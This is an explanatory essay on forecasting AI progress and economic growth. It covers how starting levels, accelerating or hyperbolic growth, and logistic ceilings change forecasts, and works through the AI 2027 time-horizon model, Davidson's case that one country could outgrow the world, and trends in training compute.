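*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that accelerating growth has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check. A system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last. On many other kinds of task, the essay says, AI systems have poor judgment and trouble recognizing their mistakes. If Redwood is right, the acceleration depends on how easily a system can check its work, so a forecaster can't assume that it extends to a whole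 programming job.

The authors also cited the faster growth of horizons in 2024 and 2025. Lifland now gives this evidence little weight because he would expect acceleration eventually, whatever the recent data showed.

### Two ways to anchor the curve

These arguments are about task lengths, so they don't imply that the starting level is irrelevant. The step from one month to two is easier than the step from one day to two, whatever the year. The 2025 code, however, attached the first doubling time to the forecast's start date. Lifland conceded this to Johnson, saying that he would have thought strong acceleration much less likely if AI systems had started from a lower horizon, but that the code had in effect fixed the acceleration to whatever the current horizon was.

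For example, a target 15 doublings above 15 minutes is about four years of work. The curve reaches it in 35.7 months when it starts at 15 minutes. The comparison case starts the same curve 36 doublings lower, at roughly 15 nanoseconds.

The published code starts shortening the doubling times wherever the forecast begins, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months even at 15 nanoseconds. Starting there requires 51 doublings instead of 15, but all 51 take 45 × (1 − 0.9^51) = 44.8 months, only 9 months more than the original forecast. When this curve reaches 15 minutes, its next doubling takes three days, while the same doubling takes 4.5 months in the original forecast.

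Suppose instead that each doubling's length belongs to the level at which it occurs, so that growth is hyperbolic. Going from 15 minutes to 30 then takes 4.5 months in every version of the forecast. The doubling before it must take 4.5/0.9, or 5 months, and the one before that 5.6 months. The 36 doublings below 15 minutes add up to

45 × (1/0.9^36 − 1)

months, which is about 1,950 months, or 163 years. The first of them alone takes more than 16 years.

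In both curves, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They differ only in whether the 4.5-month doubling time applies in spring 2025 or at a horizon of 15 minutes. The next table gives the delay in reaching the same target when the starting point is lower by various factors.

| Starting level too high by a factor of | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Shortening restarts at the new start | Each doubling's length belongs to its level |
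|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 months | 3 months | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 3.7 years | 6 months | 7 years |
| 60 billion (36 doublings) | 13.5 years | 9 months | 163 years |

If doubling time depends on the current level, starting lower than the forecaster assumed delays the forecast date by more than it would under plain exponential growth, because the extra doublings are all slower than the ones the forecaster expected. Accelerating growth can therefore make the starting level either nearly irrelevant or more important than it is under exponential growth, depending on whether doubling time is tied to the level.

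In their reply to titotal, Lifland and his colleagues argued that the doubling time should depend on the level of the horizon. If someone lowers the starting horizon, they wrote, the first doubling should take longer too, so that the whole curve shifts to a later date but has the same doubling time as before when it passes 15 minutes. They found it hard to say what a horizon of a millisecond would mean, so they also considered a very long one. Forecasters who had seen doublings speed up on the way to a horizon of 100 years would not reset the horizon to 15 minutes and keep the fast doublings.

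Restarting the curve can still be correct for one kind of mistake. Suppose METR's human times were all ten times too long. Every model's horizon, past and present, would shrink tenfold, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The 4.5-month doubling time would then apply at a horizon of 1.5 minutes, and the target would be 3.3 doublings further away. On a curve where each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, correcting this mistake adds about three months to the forecast. Correcting an overestimate of what the systems can do, and hence of how far along the curve they are, adds 19 months.

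### What the corrections changed

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, after his exchange with Johnson. Doubling times now shrank from the start in only a quarter of the runs. In most of the others they began shrinking later, with a probability that rose with the horizon. Until they begin to shrink, each doubling takes the full 4.5 months, so a lower start delays the forecast as much as it would under exponential growth. But by default the schedule of probabilities still began at the current horizon. On their page, Lifland and Jurkovic tell anyone who lowers the starting level to extend the schedule to match.

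This didn't satisfy titotal. If horizons grow exponentially for a while and then accelerate, recent data can't be evidence for the acceleration, because in the model it hasn't started yet. That left only the argument about skills, and titotal saw no reason why it should lead to a delayed start. Lifland later explained that, based on his own coding work, he expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months. A four-month project seems to him to involve much more planning and correcting than a one-month project, while the difference between one hour and four hours seems smaller. This is a reason for a delay, though it rests on one programmer's experience.

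With Lifland's parameters, the May revision moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Starting the acceleration later added about five months. The largest part of the shift, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in AI research.

A further nine months came from a mistake in how the code treated help from AI, which titotal's work exposed. Lifland estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code interpolated between these two multipliers, which put research at 3.1 times its normal speed halfway along. When titotal ran the calculation back to 2022, the multiplier was about 0.6, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of each multiplier above 1, so that the result would be 1.9 at the halfway point and never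 drop below 1.

With all the corrections, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the delay came from correcting the treatment of AI research rather than the starting level. Correcting the starting level mattered less because the real forecast began at 15 minutes, and the flaw that the nanosecond test exposed distorts the date badly only when someone changes the start.

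### The parameter that took over

The successor model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relates horizons to effective compute instead of extending them directly over time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. Separate assumptions determine how fast it grows, so the horizon rises more slowly in calendar time if investment or hiring slows, and faster if AI speeds up research. The main milestone is now an "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff but needn't be 30 times as fast. The project's median dates for full automation of coding are three to five years later than in the 2025 forecast, mostly because the project expects less help from AI before that point.

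The new model still assumes that doublings get easier. Each doubling of the horizon requires a constant fraction of the effective compute that the previous one required, and the project calls this fraction the doubling difficulty growth factor. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and anything below 1 means acceleration. Lifland's central value is 0.92, compared with 0.9 in the old model. At 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the effective compute required for the first doubling, instead of 10 times. With his estimate of 5.5 months for the current doubling time, that would take nearly six years if effective compute kept growing at its present pace.

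Lifland told AXRP that he had chosen the old 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the new model, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in horizon would be, without working out what they implied for the factor. He then looked for a value that came close to those judgments, giving some weight to its fit to past data. The resulting function did not match his estimates well, because it has doublings getting easier too quickly at short horizons compared with long ones, but he found no better function that was equally simple.

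In the August 2026 interview, he put 90% on super-exponential growth and 10% on exponential or slowing growth, with a wide spread in how strong the acceleration is. Some of that 90% covers growth that barely accelerates. Suppose effective compute keeps its pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the target is 15 doublings away. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, reaching the target takes 36 months. It takes 40 months at a factor of 0.92 and 48 at 0.95. At 0.99 it takes 63 months, close to the 67.5 months of exponential growth, because the doubling time shortens too little before the target is reached.

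The differences are much larger in the full model than in the simple sum. Kwa reports in a note for METR that this factor alone can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it. A reader who changed only this factor, setting it to 1, got 2042. The range is probably wider because Lifland expects investment, chip production and research staff to grow more slowly in a few years. A forecast that misses the fast years then covers its remaining doublings more slowly.

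Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well, put the blow-up date in 2045 and have just as good a forecast. Lifland said the problem was unavoidable for now. METR's trend was better than anything forecasters had before, but they still disagreed about how to extend it and what horizon an automated coder would need.

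## The case that accelerating growth makes the starting point decisive

If each doubling takes less time as the level rises, a smaller rival has less and also grows more slowly. The leader's advantage then widens every year, even if the leader does nothing to extend it. Some researchers think national economies could grow this way once AI systems can do all the work that people do. In that case, the country or alliance that was largest when the acceleration began would end up producing nearly everything.

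### The equation and its blow-up date

Under hyperbolic growth, a larger quantity grows proportionally faster. The usual equation for a quantity Y is

Y′ = k × Y^(1+a)

where Y′ is the amount that Y gains per year, and k and a are positive constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, k × Y^a. If a were zero, the growth rate would be k at every level, which is exponential growth. If a is 1, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast.

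To solve the equation, divide both sides by Y^(1+a) and integrate from the starting level Y0:

Y0^(−a) − Y^(−a) = a × k × t

Rearranging gives

Y = Y0 / (1 − a × k × Y0^a × t)^(1/a)

The bracket shrinks to zero, and Y becomes infinite, when t equals 1/(a × k × Y0^a). Since k × Y0^a is the growth rate at the start, the blow-up date comes after

1 / (a × initial growth rate)

years. A quantity that starts out growing 4% a year reaches it in 25 years if a is 1, and in 50 years if a is 0.5. Each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before, so at a = 1 every doubling takes half as long as the last. (The 10% shortening in the AI 2027 forecast corresponds to an a of about 0.15.)

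### World population and output

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over some 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was partly a joke, but the reasoning behind the curve was serious. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts their argument that human populations can grow faster than exponentially because people communicate and cooperate. In the 1970s and 1980s the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections, but from about 1993 population fell behind it.

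The economist Michael Kremer took up the idea in 1993, using population figures that go back a million years. He argued that more people have more ideas, and that better technology then supports more people. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, applied the same reasoning to world output since 10,000 BCE.

Roodman uses arithmetic to show why improving technology makes growth accelerate. Suppose an economy uses one unit of technology and one unit of all other inputs to produce one unit of output. If people reinvest enough to double the other inputs, output doubles. If they double technology as well, output quadruples. In the next generation they have four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, whereas without better technology it would double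 each time.

His fitted model includes random shocks, which can have very large effects. In 20 simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BCE, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

The recent growth rate points to a date later than 2047. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% growth a year. In a comment on a critic's post, Roodman puts *a* at about 0.55. Ignoring the random shocks, the formula gives a blow-up date 50 years after 2019, around 2069. A date of 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year. Roodman finds that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts from earlier history, and that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than predicted.

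The critic, Ben Garfinkel, found very little evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted population data up to 1700, the range for *a* was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. The data are therefore consistent with exponential growth, though he thinks they are too poor to settle anything. He considers it at least as plausible that the growth rate rose once, when farming economies became industrial ones with fossil fuels, organized research and new institutions.

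The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a model with separate eras, each with its own growth rate, needs more parameters than a single accelerating trend and fits the data after 1500 badly. He accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. But by the usual estimates, population grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1, far more than anyone believes. If the estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of two or more, which Christiano found plausible, this comparison is no longer evidence for acceleration.

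Part of the dispute is about which claim is being tested. Kremer's version has a = 1, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Roodman points out in a comment on Garfinkel's post that any value above zero leads to a blow-up date, so refuting a = 1 would not refute acceleration. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Andrey Korotayev accepts the fit but rejects the forecast, reading the blow-up date as the point after which development slows down.

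All this evidence concerns the world as a whole. There is much less support for the idea that large countries outgrow small ones. Garfinkel notes that modern growth rates vary enormously between countries and that population size doesn't explain the variation well. One would expect such a weak relationship if a discovery in one country soon benefits the others. A race between countries will be hyperbolic only if each country's growth depends mainly on its own size.

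### How one economy could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could bring this about. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

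Davidson expects that to change with AGI, by which he means AI that can do both the mental and physical work people do. A country could then use its output to make more labor, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output and then still more labor. In Kremer's account, more output led to more people, who raised output further, but in most of the world rising incomes now go with smaller families. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

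His illustration gives every country the same hyperbolic equation, with a = 1, but a different starting level. If one economy starts eight times as large as another and at first grows 3% a year, the smaller one at first grows 0.375% a year. The larger economy is 18.5 times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 71 times its size after 30. After 31 years it produces 99% of their joint output. By then it is 14 times its original size and doubles in less than two years, while the smaller one has grown by 13%.

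How soon a lead becomes overwhelming depends heavily on how large it was. If the leader starts r times as large as the follower and has since grown G-fold, the equation gives

current lead = 1 + (r − 1) × G

at a = 1. For other values, raise the lead, r and G to the power a. The table shows how much the leader must grow before it produces 99% of the total.

| Leader's share of output at the start | Growth needed if a = 1 | Growth needed if a = 0.55 |
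|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2,400-fold | 86,000-fold |
| 60% | 196-fold | 1,060-fold |
| 70% | 74-fold | 220-fold |
| 75% | 49-fold | 120-fold |
| 89% (an eightfold lead) | 14-fold | 21-fold |

In the equation, any majority eventually leads to dominance, but a bare majority does so only if growth keeps accelerating through an expansion of several thousandfold. Davidson thinks technology could eventually allow output to double in weeks, which would make such an expansion quick. But a forecaster who doubts that growth would keep accelerating through so large an expansion should also doubt that a 51% share is decisive.

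### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson tests the argument against several objections, including one about trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners.

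The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half alone. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%. China could pass one half instead if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-up.

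Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making chips requires firms in many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson replies that the damage could be brief. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a leader that produced more than half the total would still do so. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate trade terms that preserve its lead. He argues that a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance when output doubles every year or faster.

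That reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 70 of the world's 100 units of output and loses two thirds of them, while everyone else loses a fifth of theirs. The leader then has about 23 units and the others have 24, so it has lost its majority. Under the hyperbolic equation, it now grows more slowly than they do.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy technologies the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, with its graph of performance against computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train on the outputs of any model that a company sells access to, and take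 apart any robot or chip they can buy.

He also expects American companies to spread the technology themselves. AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and manual labor, and most of those are outside the United States. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but the ban would cost its companies most of their foreign revenue and might send the business to Chinese competitors.

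Imperfect copying can keep a follower close to the leader, but only if the copying speeds up as the leader does. A country that adopts everything five years late is 14% behind the leader if output grows 3% a year, and 97% behind if output doubles every year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out on downhill stretches because a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. In the central scenario of its model, late adoption of AI leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. If followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, their copying could speed up too and shorten the delay, but if only the leader has it, people elsewhere must reverse-engineer its products at the old pace.

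A majority that shuts out the minority sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to shut anyone out. Davidson answers that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

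He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try, by extending their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. He doesn't know how hard it would be to stop copying, or whether anyone will make the effort.

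Even a successful leader might not keep its position, because the others could catch up once its technology reached its limits. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### Whether a lead compounds or fades

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, modeled the contest between compounding and copying. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. After any initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, these change each year by

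x′ = λx × x + β × z

z′ = ρ × x + λz × z

Copying makes λx negative. At −0.14, it would halve the technological advantage about every five years if nothing else happened. Two effects work in the other direction. Wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). If both λ terms are negative, the advantage compounds when

β × ρ > λx × λz

and otherwise it fades. In one of Sytsma's illustrations both λ terms are −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so a lead grows despite fast copying. In another, with λ terms of −0.25, a β of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.1, the left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.06, so the lead disappears. Leads also compound if better AI speeds up AI research enough to make λx positive.

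This condition does not depend on the size of the head start. A lead of any size compounds if the feedback is strong enough and fades otherwise. The starting point determines which country is ahead at first, but whether that country stays ahead depends on the feedback and on how fast others copy. Davidson's requirement of more than half of world output does not apply here, because each side's growth depends on its advantage in AI, not its total size.

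Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying values. In a shorter essay on the results, he reports that 40% to 60% of them ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. To get 100 times ahead, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. In 96% of these cases, λx was positive.

Those percentages are weak evidence of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew λx evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.5, so in more than 60% of the draws the leader's technological advantage was already set to reinforce itself. A range centered on zero would have produced fewer extreme outcomes. He describes the results as patterns in the model, not calibrated forecasts.

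The simulations are more informative about timing. Sytsma also tested policies a follower could use to slow the leader down, and found that weak policies adopted early worked better than strong ones adopted late. A policy that works when the leader's income is twice the follower's can fail when it is five times the follower's. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, restricting its research and its capacity to expand prevented a 100-fold gap in over 90% of cases with negative λx, but in only 12% of cases with positive λx.

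### An economist's case against the explosion

Robert Solow won a Nobel prize for models in which growth does not keep accelerating. In his standard model, people reinvest output in machines and skills, but labor and technology grow at fixed rates that output does not affect. The economy therefore settles into steady growth, however rich or poor it was at the start. Roodman recounts Solow's joke that saying a quantity will eventually pass any limit is very different from saying it will do so "before Christmas". Income per person in industrial countries had grown steadily over the previous century, which supported Solow's approach.

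Roodman objects that Solow got steady growth by assuming it. Richer societies spend more on research, so a fixed rate of technical progress is hard to defend. When Roodman lets output affect technology and every other input, most plausible versions of the model produce explosive growth, even if new ideas become harder to find. With AGI, the labor supply would no longer have to grow at a fixed rate either. Solow's conclusion can still hold after both changes if some other essential input, such as energy or land, can't grow with output.

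Economists who expect faster growth often expect far less than Davidson's scenario requires. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the rest behind. RAND simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 suggest that adopting AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to growth of 2% or 3% a year, that gives a doubling time of 10 to 12 years. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, thought the economy could switch to explosive growth, but historical trends suggested to him that the switch was about 150 years away.

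### When a smaller start still wins

Under hyperbolic growth, a smaller rival can overtake a larger one only if its initial growth rate, k × Y0^a, is the higher of the two. (This assumes that a is the same for both.) After t years, a growth rate that began at g has become

1 / (1/g − a × t)

so whichever quantity grows faster at the start continues to do so, by a widening margin. If both follow exactly the same equation, the smaller one is always slower and never catches up. To win, it needs a larger k. At a = 1, a rival with a tenth of the leader's output needs a k more than ten times as large.

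Suppose a = 1, A starts at 100 and grows 10% a year, and B starts at 10 and grows 20% a year. These initial rates are continuous, and both rise with the level. After t years, A is at 100/(1 − 0.1t) and B is at 10/(1 − 0.2t). The two are equal when 90 = 19t, so B catches up after 4.7 years, with both at 190. If the growth rates had stayed fixed, B would have needed 23 years.

The next table gives the crossing time for other values of B's initial growth rate.

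| B's initial growth rate | If both rates stay fixed | If both grow hyperbolically |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | never | never |
| 11% | 230 years | 9.0 years |
| 15% | 46 years | 6.4 years |
| 20% | 23 years | 4.7 years |
| 40% | 7.7 years | 2.3 years |

A small advantage in growth rate therefore matters far more than it does under exponential growth. A forecaster who is unsure whether B grows at 9% or 11% can't tell whether B will overtake A in nine years or never.

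A smaller economy can get the higher growth rate by copying or by using a better technology. Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world by building machines that reproduce themselves. If it began with $1 trillion worth of these machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. He had estimated that the doubling time would be about a year soon after AGI. At that pace the company would need 8.6 years to catch up, even if the rest of the world didn't grow, and he doubts that it could keep its lead in AI for that long. He later came to see faster doubling as more plausible.

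Accelerating growth can make the starting level irrelevant in one forecast and decisive in another, as the example of A and B also shows. Suppose B starts at 1 instead of 10. If it still grows 20% a year at first, it overtakes A after 5.0 years, less than three months later than before. In the AI 2027 code, the first doubling likewise took 4.5 months for any starting horizon. But if B's growth rate depends on its level and k is unchanged, B grows only 2% a year at first. A reaches its blow-up date after 10 years, while B would need 50, so B never overtakes A.

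## The case that neither decides, because growth rates change and growth meets limits

In the example of A and B, each growth rate is either fixed or follows from the level reached, but real growth rates have causes that can run out. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is roughly the product of the growth in training costs, about 3.5-fold a year, and the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year since 2023.

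If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only through improvements in chips, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 1.7 years. A thousandfold error in the starting level would then shift the forecast by 17 years instead of a little over four. But a forecaster can't use today's level of training compute or its growth rate to predict when budgets will stop rising.

### The logistic curve and its ceiling

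The simplest formula for growth that meets a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve. A quantity Y on this curve has a growth rate of

r × (1 − Y/K)

where r is the growth rate far below the limit and K is the ceiling, the level at which growth stops. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of r, so the curve looks exponential (which makes a ceiling hard to see in early data). At half the ceiling the growth rate has halved, and at 90% only a tenth of it is left. From a starting level Y0, the level after t years is

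Y = K / (1 + (K/Y0 − 1) × e^(−rt))

Take a leader at 100 that grows 10% a year and a challenger at 1 that grows 50% a year, both at continuous rates. With no ceiling, the crossing time is ln 100 divided by 0.4, or 11.5 years, and the two meet at a level of 316. (If the percentages compound once a year instead, they meet after 14.8 years at 412.)

If the challenger has a ceiling of 80 and the leader has none, the challenger never reaches even the leader's starting level. With a ceiling of 10,000, the challenger is at only about 3% of its ceiling when it catches the leader, about a month later than it would with no ceiling.

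| Challenger's ceiling | Catches up after | Falls behind again after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 years | never |
| 10,000 | 11.6 years | 46 years |
| 1,000 | 12.6 years | 23 years |
| 600 | 14.8 years | 16.4 years |
| 500 | never | – |
| 80 | never | – |

A ceiling of 500 is well above the expected crossing point of 316, yet it keeps the challenger behind for good. The challenger slows as it approaches 500, and the leader passes 500 while the challenger is still at about 430. The challenger can take the lead only if the ceiling is above roughly 590. A forecaster who only checks that the ceiling is above the expected crossing point can therefore pick the wrong winner.

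If the leader has the same ceiling of 500, the challenger catches up after 12.1 years, but both level off at 500 and the lead disappears. In the long run, the ceilings determine the order, and the growth rates determine only how soon each quantity approaches its ceiling. These dates would change again if the leader improved faster when a challenger appeared. A fixed target above the ceiling is never reached, however well the forecaster knows the growth rate.

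### OpenAI's "AI and compute"

The main cause of a famous growth rate in AI disappeared within a few years. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas a two-year doubling time would have given a sevenfold increase. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

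OpenAI recognized that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. But the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away. It expected the trend could last several more years.

At that growth rate, spending would have reached the limit in five years. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings, and each doubling takes 3.4 months if the price of computing doesn't change. Raising the limit tenfold would have added only another 11 months, for the same reason that a wrong starting level makes little difference when growth is this fast. Carey (2018), in a guest post for AI Impacts two months after OpenAI's analysis, warned that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

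*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives dates for the warning, based on Google's cloud prices for its AI chips. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. By October 2022, the cost would have passed the $3.5 billion spent to build the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. By October 2024, it would have passed the Apollo program's annual cost, scaled to today's economy, and in June 2026 a single model would have cost more than US GDP.

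Cheaper computing delayed the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser also doubted that manufacturers could supply enough chips or that engineers could keep so many working together. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. Their own figures suggest it had begun to break. GPT-3, which they counted as part of the trend, used 3,640 units of computing when the trend line was at 20,000, so it was about eight months behind.

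CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* likewise found that computing for the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly in the early 2020s. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth since 2020, less than half the old rate of about elevenfold. Over six years, the old rate (doubling every 3.4 months) gives a 2.4-million-fold increase, while the newer rate (doubling every 5.2 months) gives a 15,000-fold increase. A forecaster who had kept the 2018 rate would have expected computing to reach a level by mid-2024 that it actually takes until mid-2026 to reach.

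So the critics were right about the growth rate, though growth after the break was still extremely fast. Lohn and Musser thought computing would keep growing but progress would depend increasingly on better algorithms. They probably didn't expect spending to grow as much as it did. In 2018 OpenAI put the world's whole hardware budget at $1 trillion a year, and by 2026 investment in AI chips and data centers alone was approaching that figure. The limit on what people will spend can change, which makes it hard to use in a forecast.

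### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole, so their share of the total has grown towards a fixed limit of 100%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, and the world's stock had tripled in 2025.

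Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's supply and grow fourfold a year while the world's supply grows threefold. Their share rises by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. If this growth continued, their share would reach 100% after 5.6 years, after which the companies could grow no faster than the world's supply.

If the companies started with a 10% share, they would need eight years to reach 100%, which is only moderately longer. They would get there sooner if the world's supply grew more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and if the world's stock grew at that pace too, the companies would go from 20% to 100% in 3.4 years. In practice, they would slow down earlier, because other users have long-term contracts for much of the supply.

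After that, fourfold growth would require the world to build chips much faster. Epoch AI calculates that even with better chips, investment would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. One trillion dollars is nearly 1% of world output, so after seven doublings investment would exceed all of it. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because even constant spending would add chips to the stock for years, and each generation of chips would be better than the last.

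Other causes of growth also have limits. Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that their length had increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile because starting later would give a better result. If that trend continues, developers will reach the limit around 2027. Unless something else made up the difference, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

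Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that a company that needs less than $30 million worth of chips can rent them almost at once, while a data center costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to build.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates what happens when funding stops rising. It treats a $140 billion training system in 2028 as borderline plausible, but not the $770 billion system that the trend would require by 2030. Growth would then fall from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

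### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Slower growth in computing power matters for forecasts of AI abilities only if the abilities depend on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how METR's time horizons would respond. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute (training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A). If the horizon rises as a fixed power γ of effective compute, then

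growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

Algorithms don't improve by themselves either. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, which use computing power E, and new ideas may get harder to find as A rises. The paper uses a standard equation from the economics of research, in which A gains each year an amount proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down only when the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Everything on the right-hand side of the first equation therefore comes from computing power. When C and E grow at the same rate,

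growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

As a check, the three researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's models share the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relation was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales but flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers consider this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

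They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. At 50% success, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

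Harder targets are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. The starting level also matters more once growth slows, because each doubling takes longer. A tenfold error in the horizon shifts the forecast by 3.8 years instead of 1.9 if the growth rate halves before those doublings happen. A company that completes its doublings before the slowdown gains a lead that others can't quickly close.

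Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario illustrative, and it depends on a budget that OpenAI could change. It also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labor hardly changes the result. AI labor could change it a great deal, because the number of AI researchers could grow faster than a company's staff.

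### Kurzweil's successive S-curves

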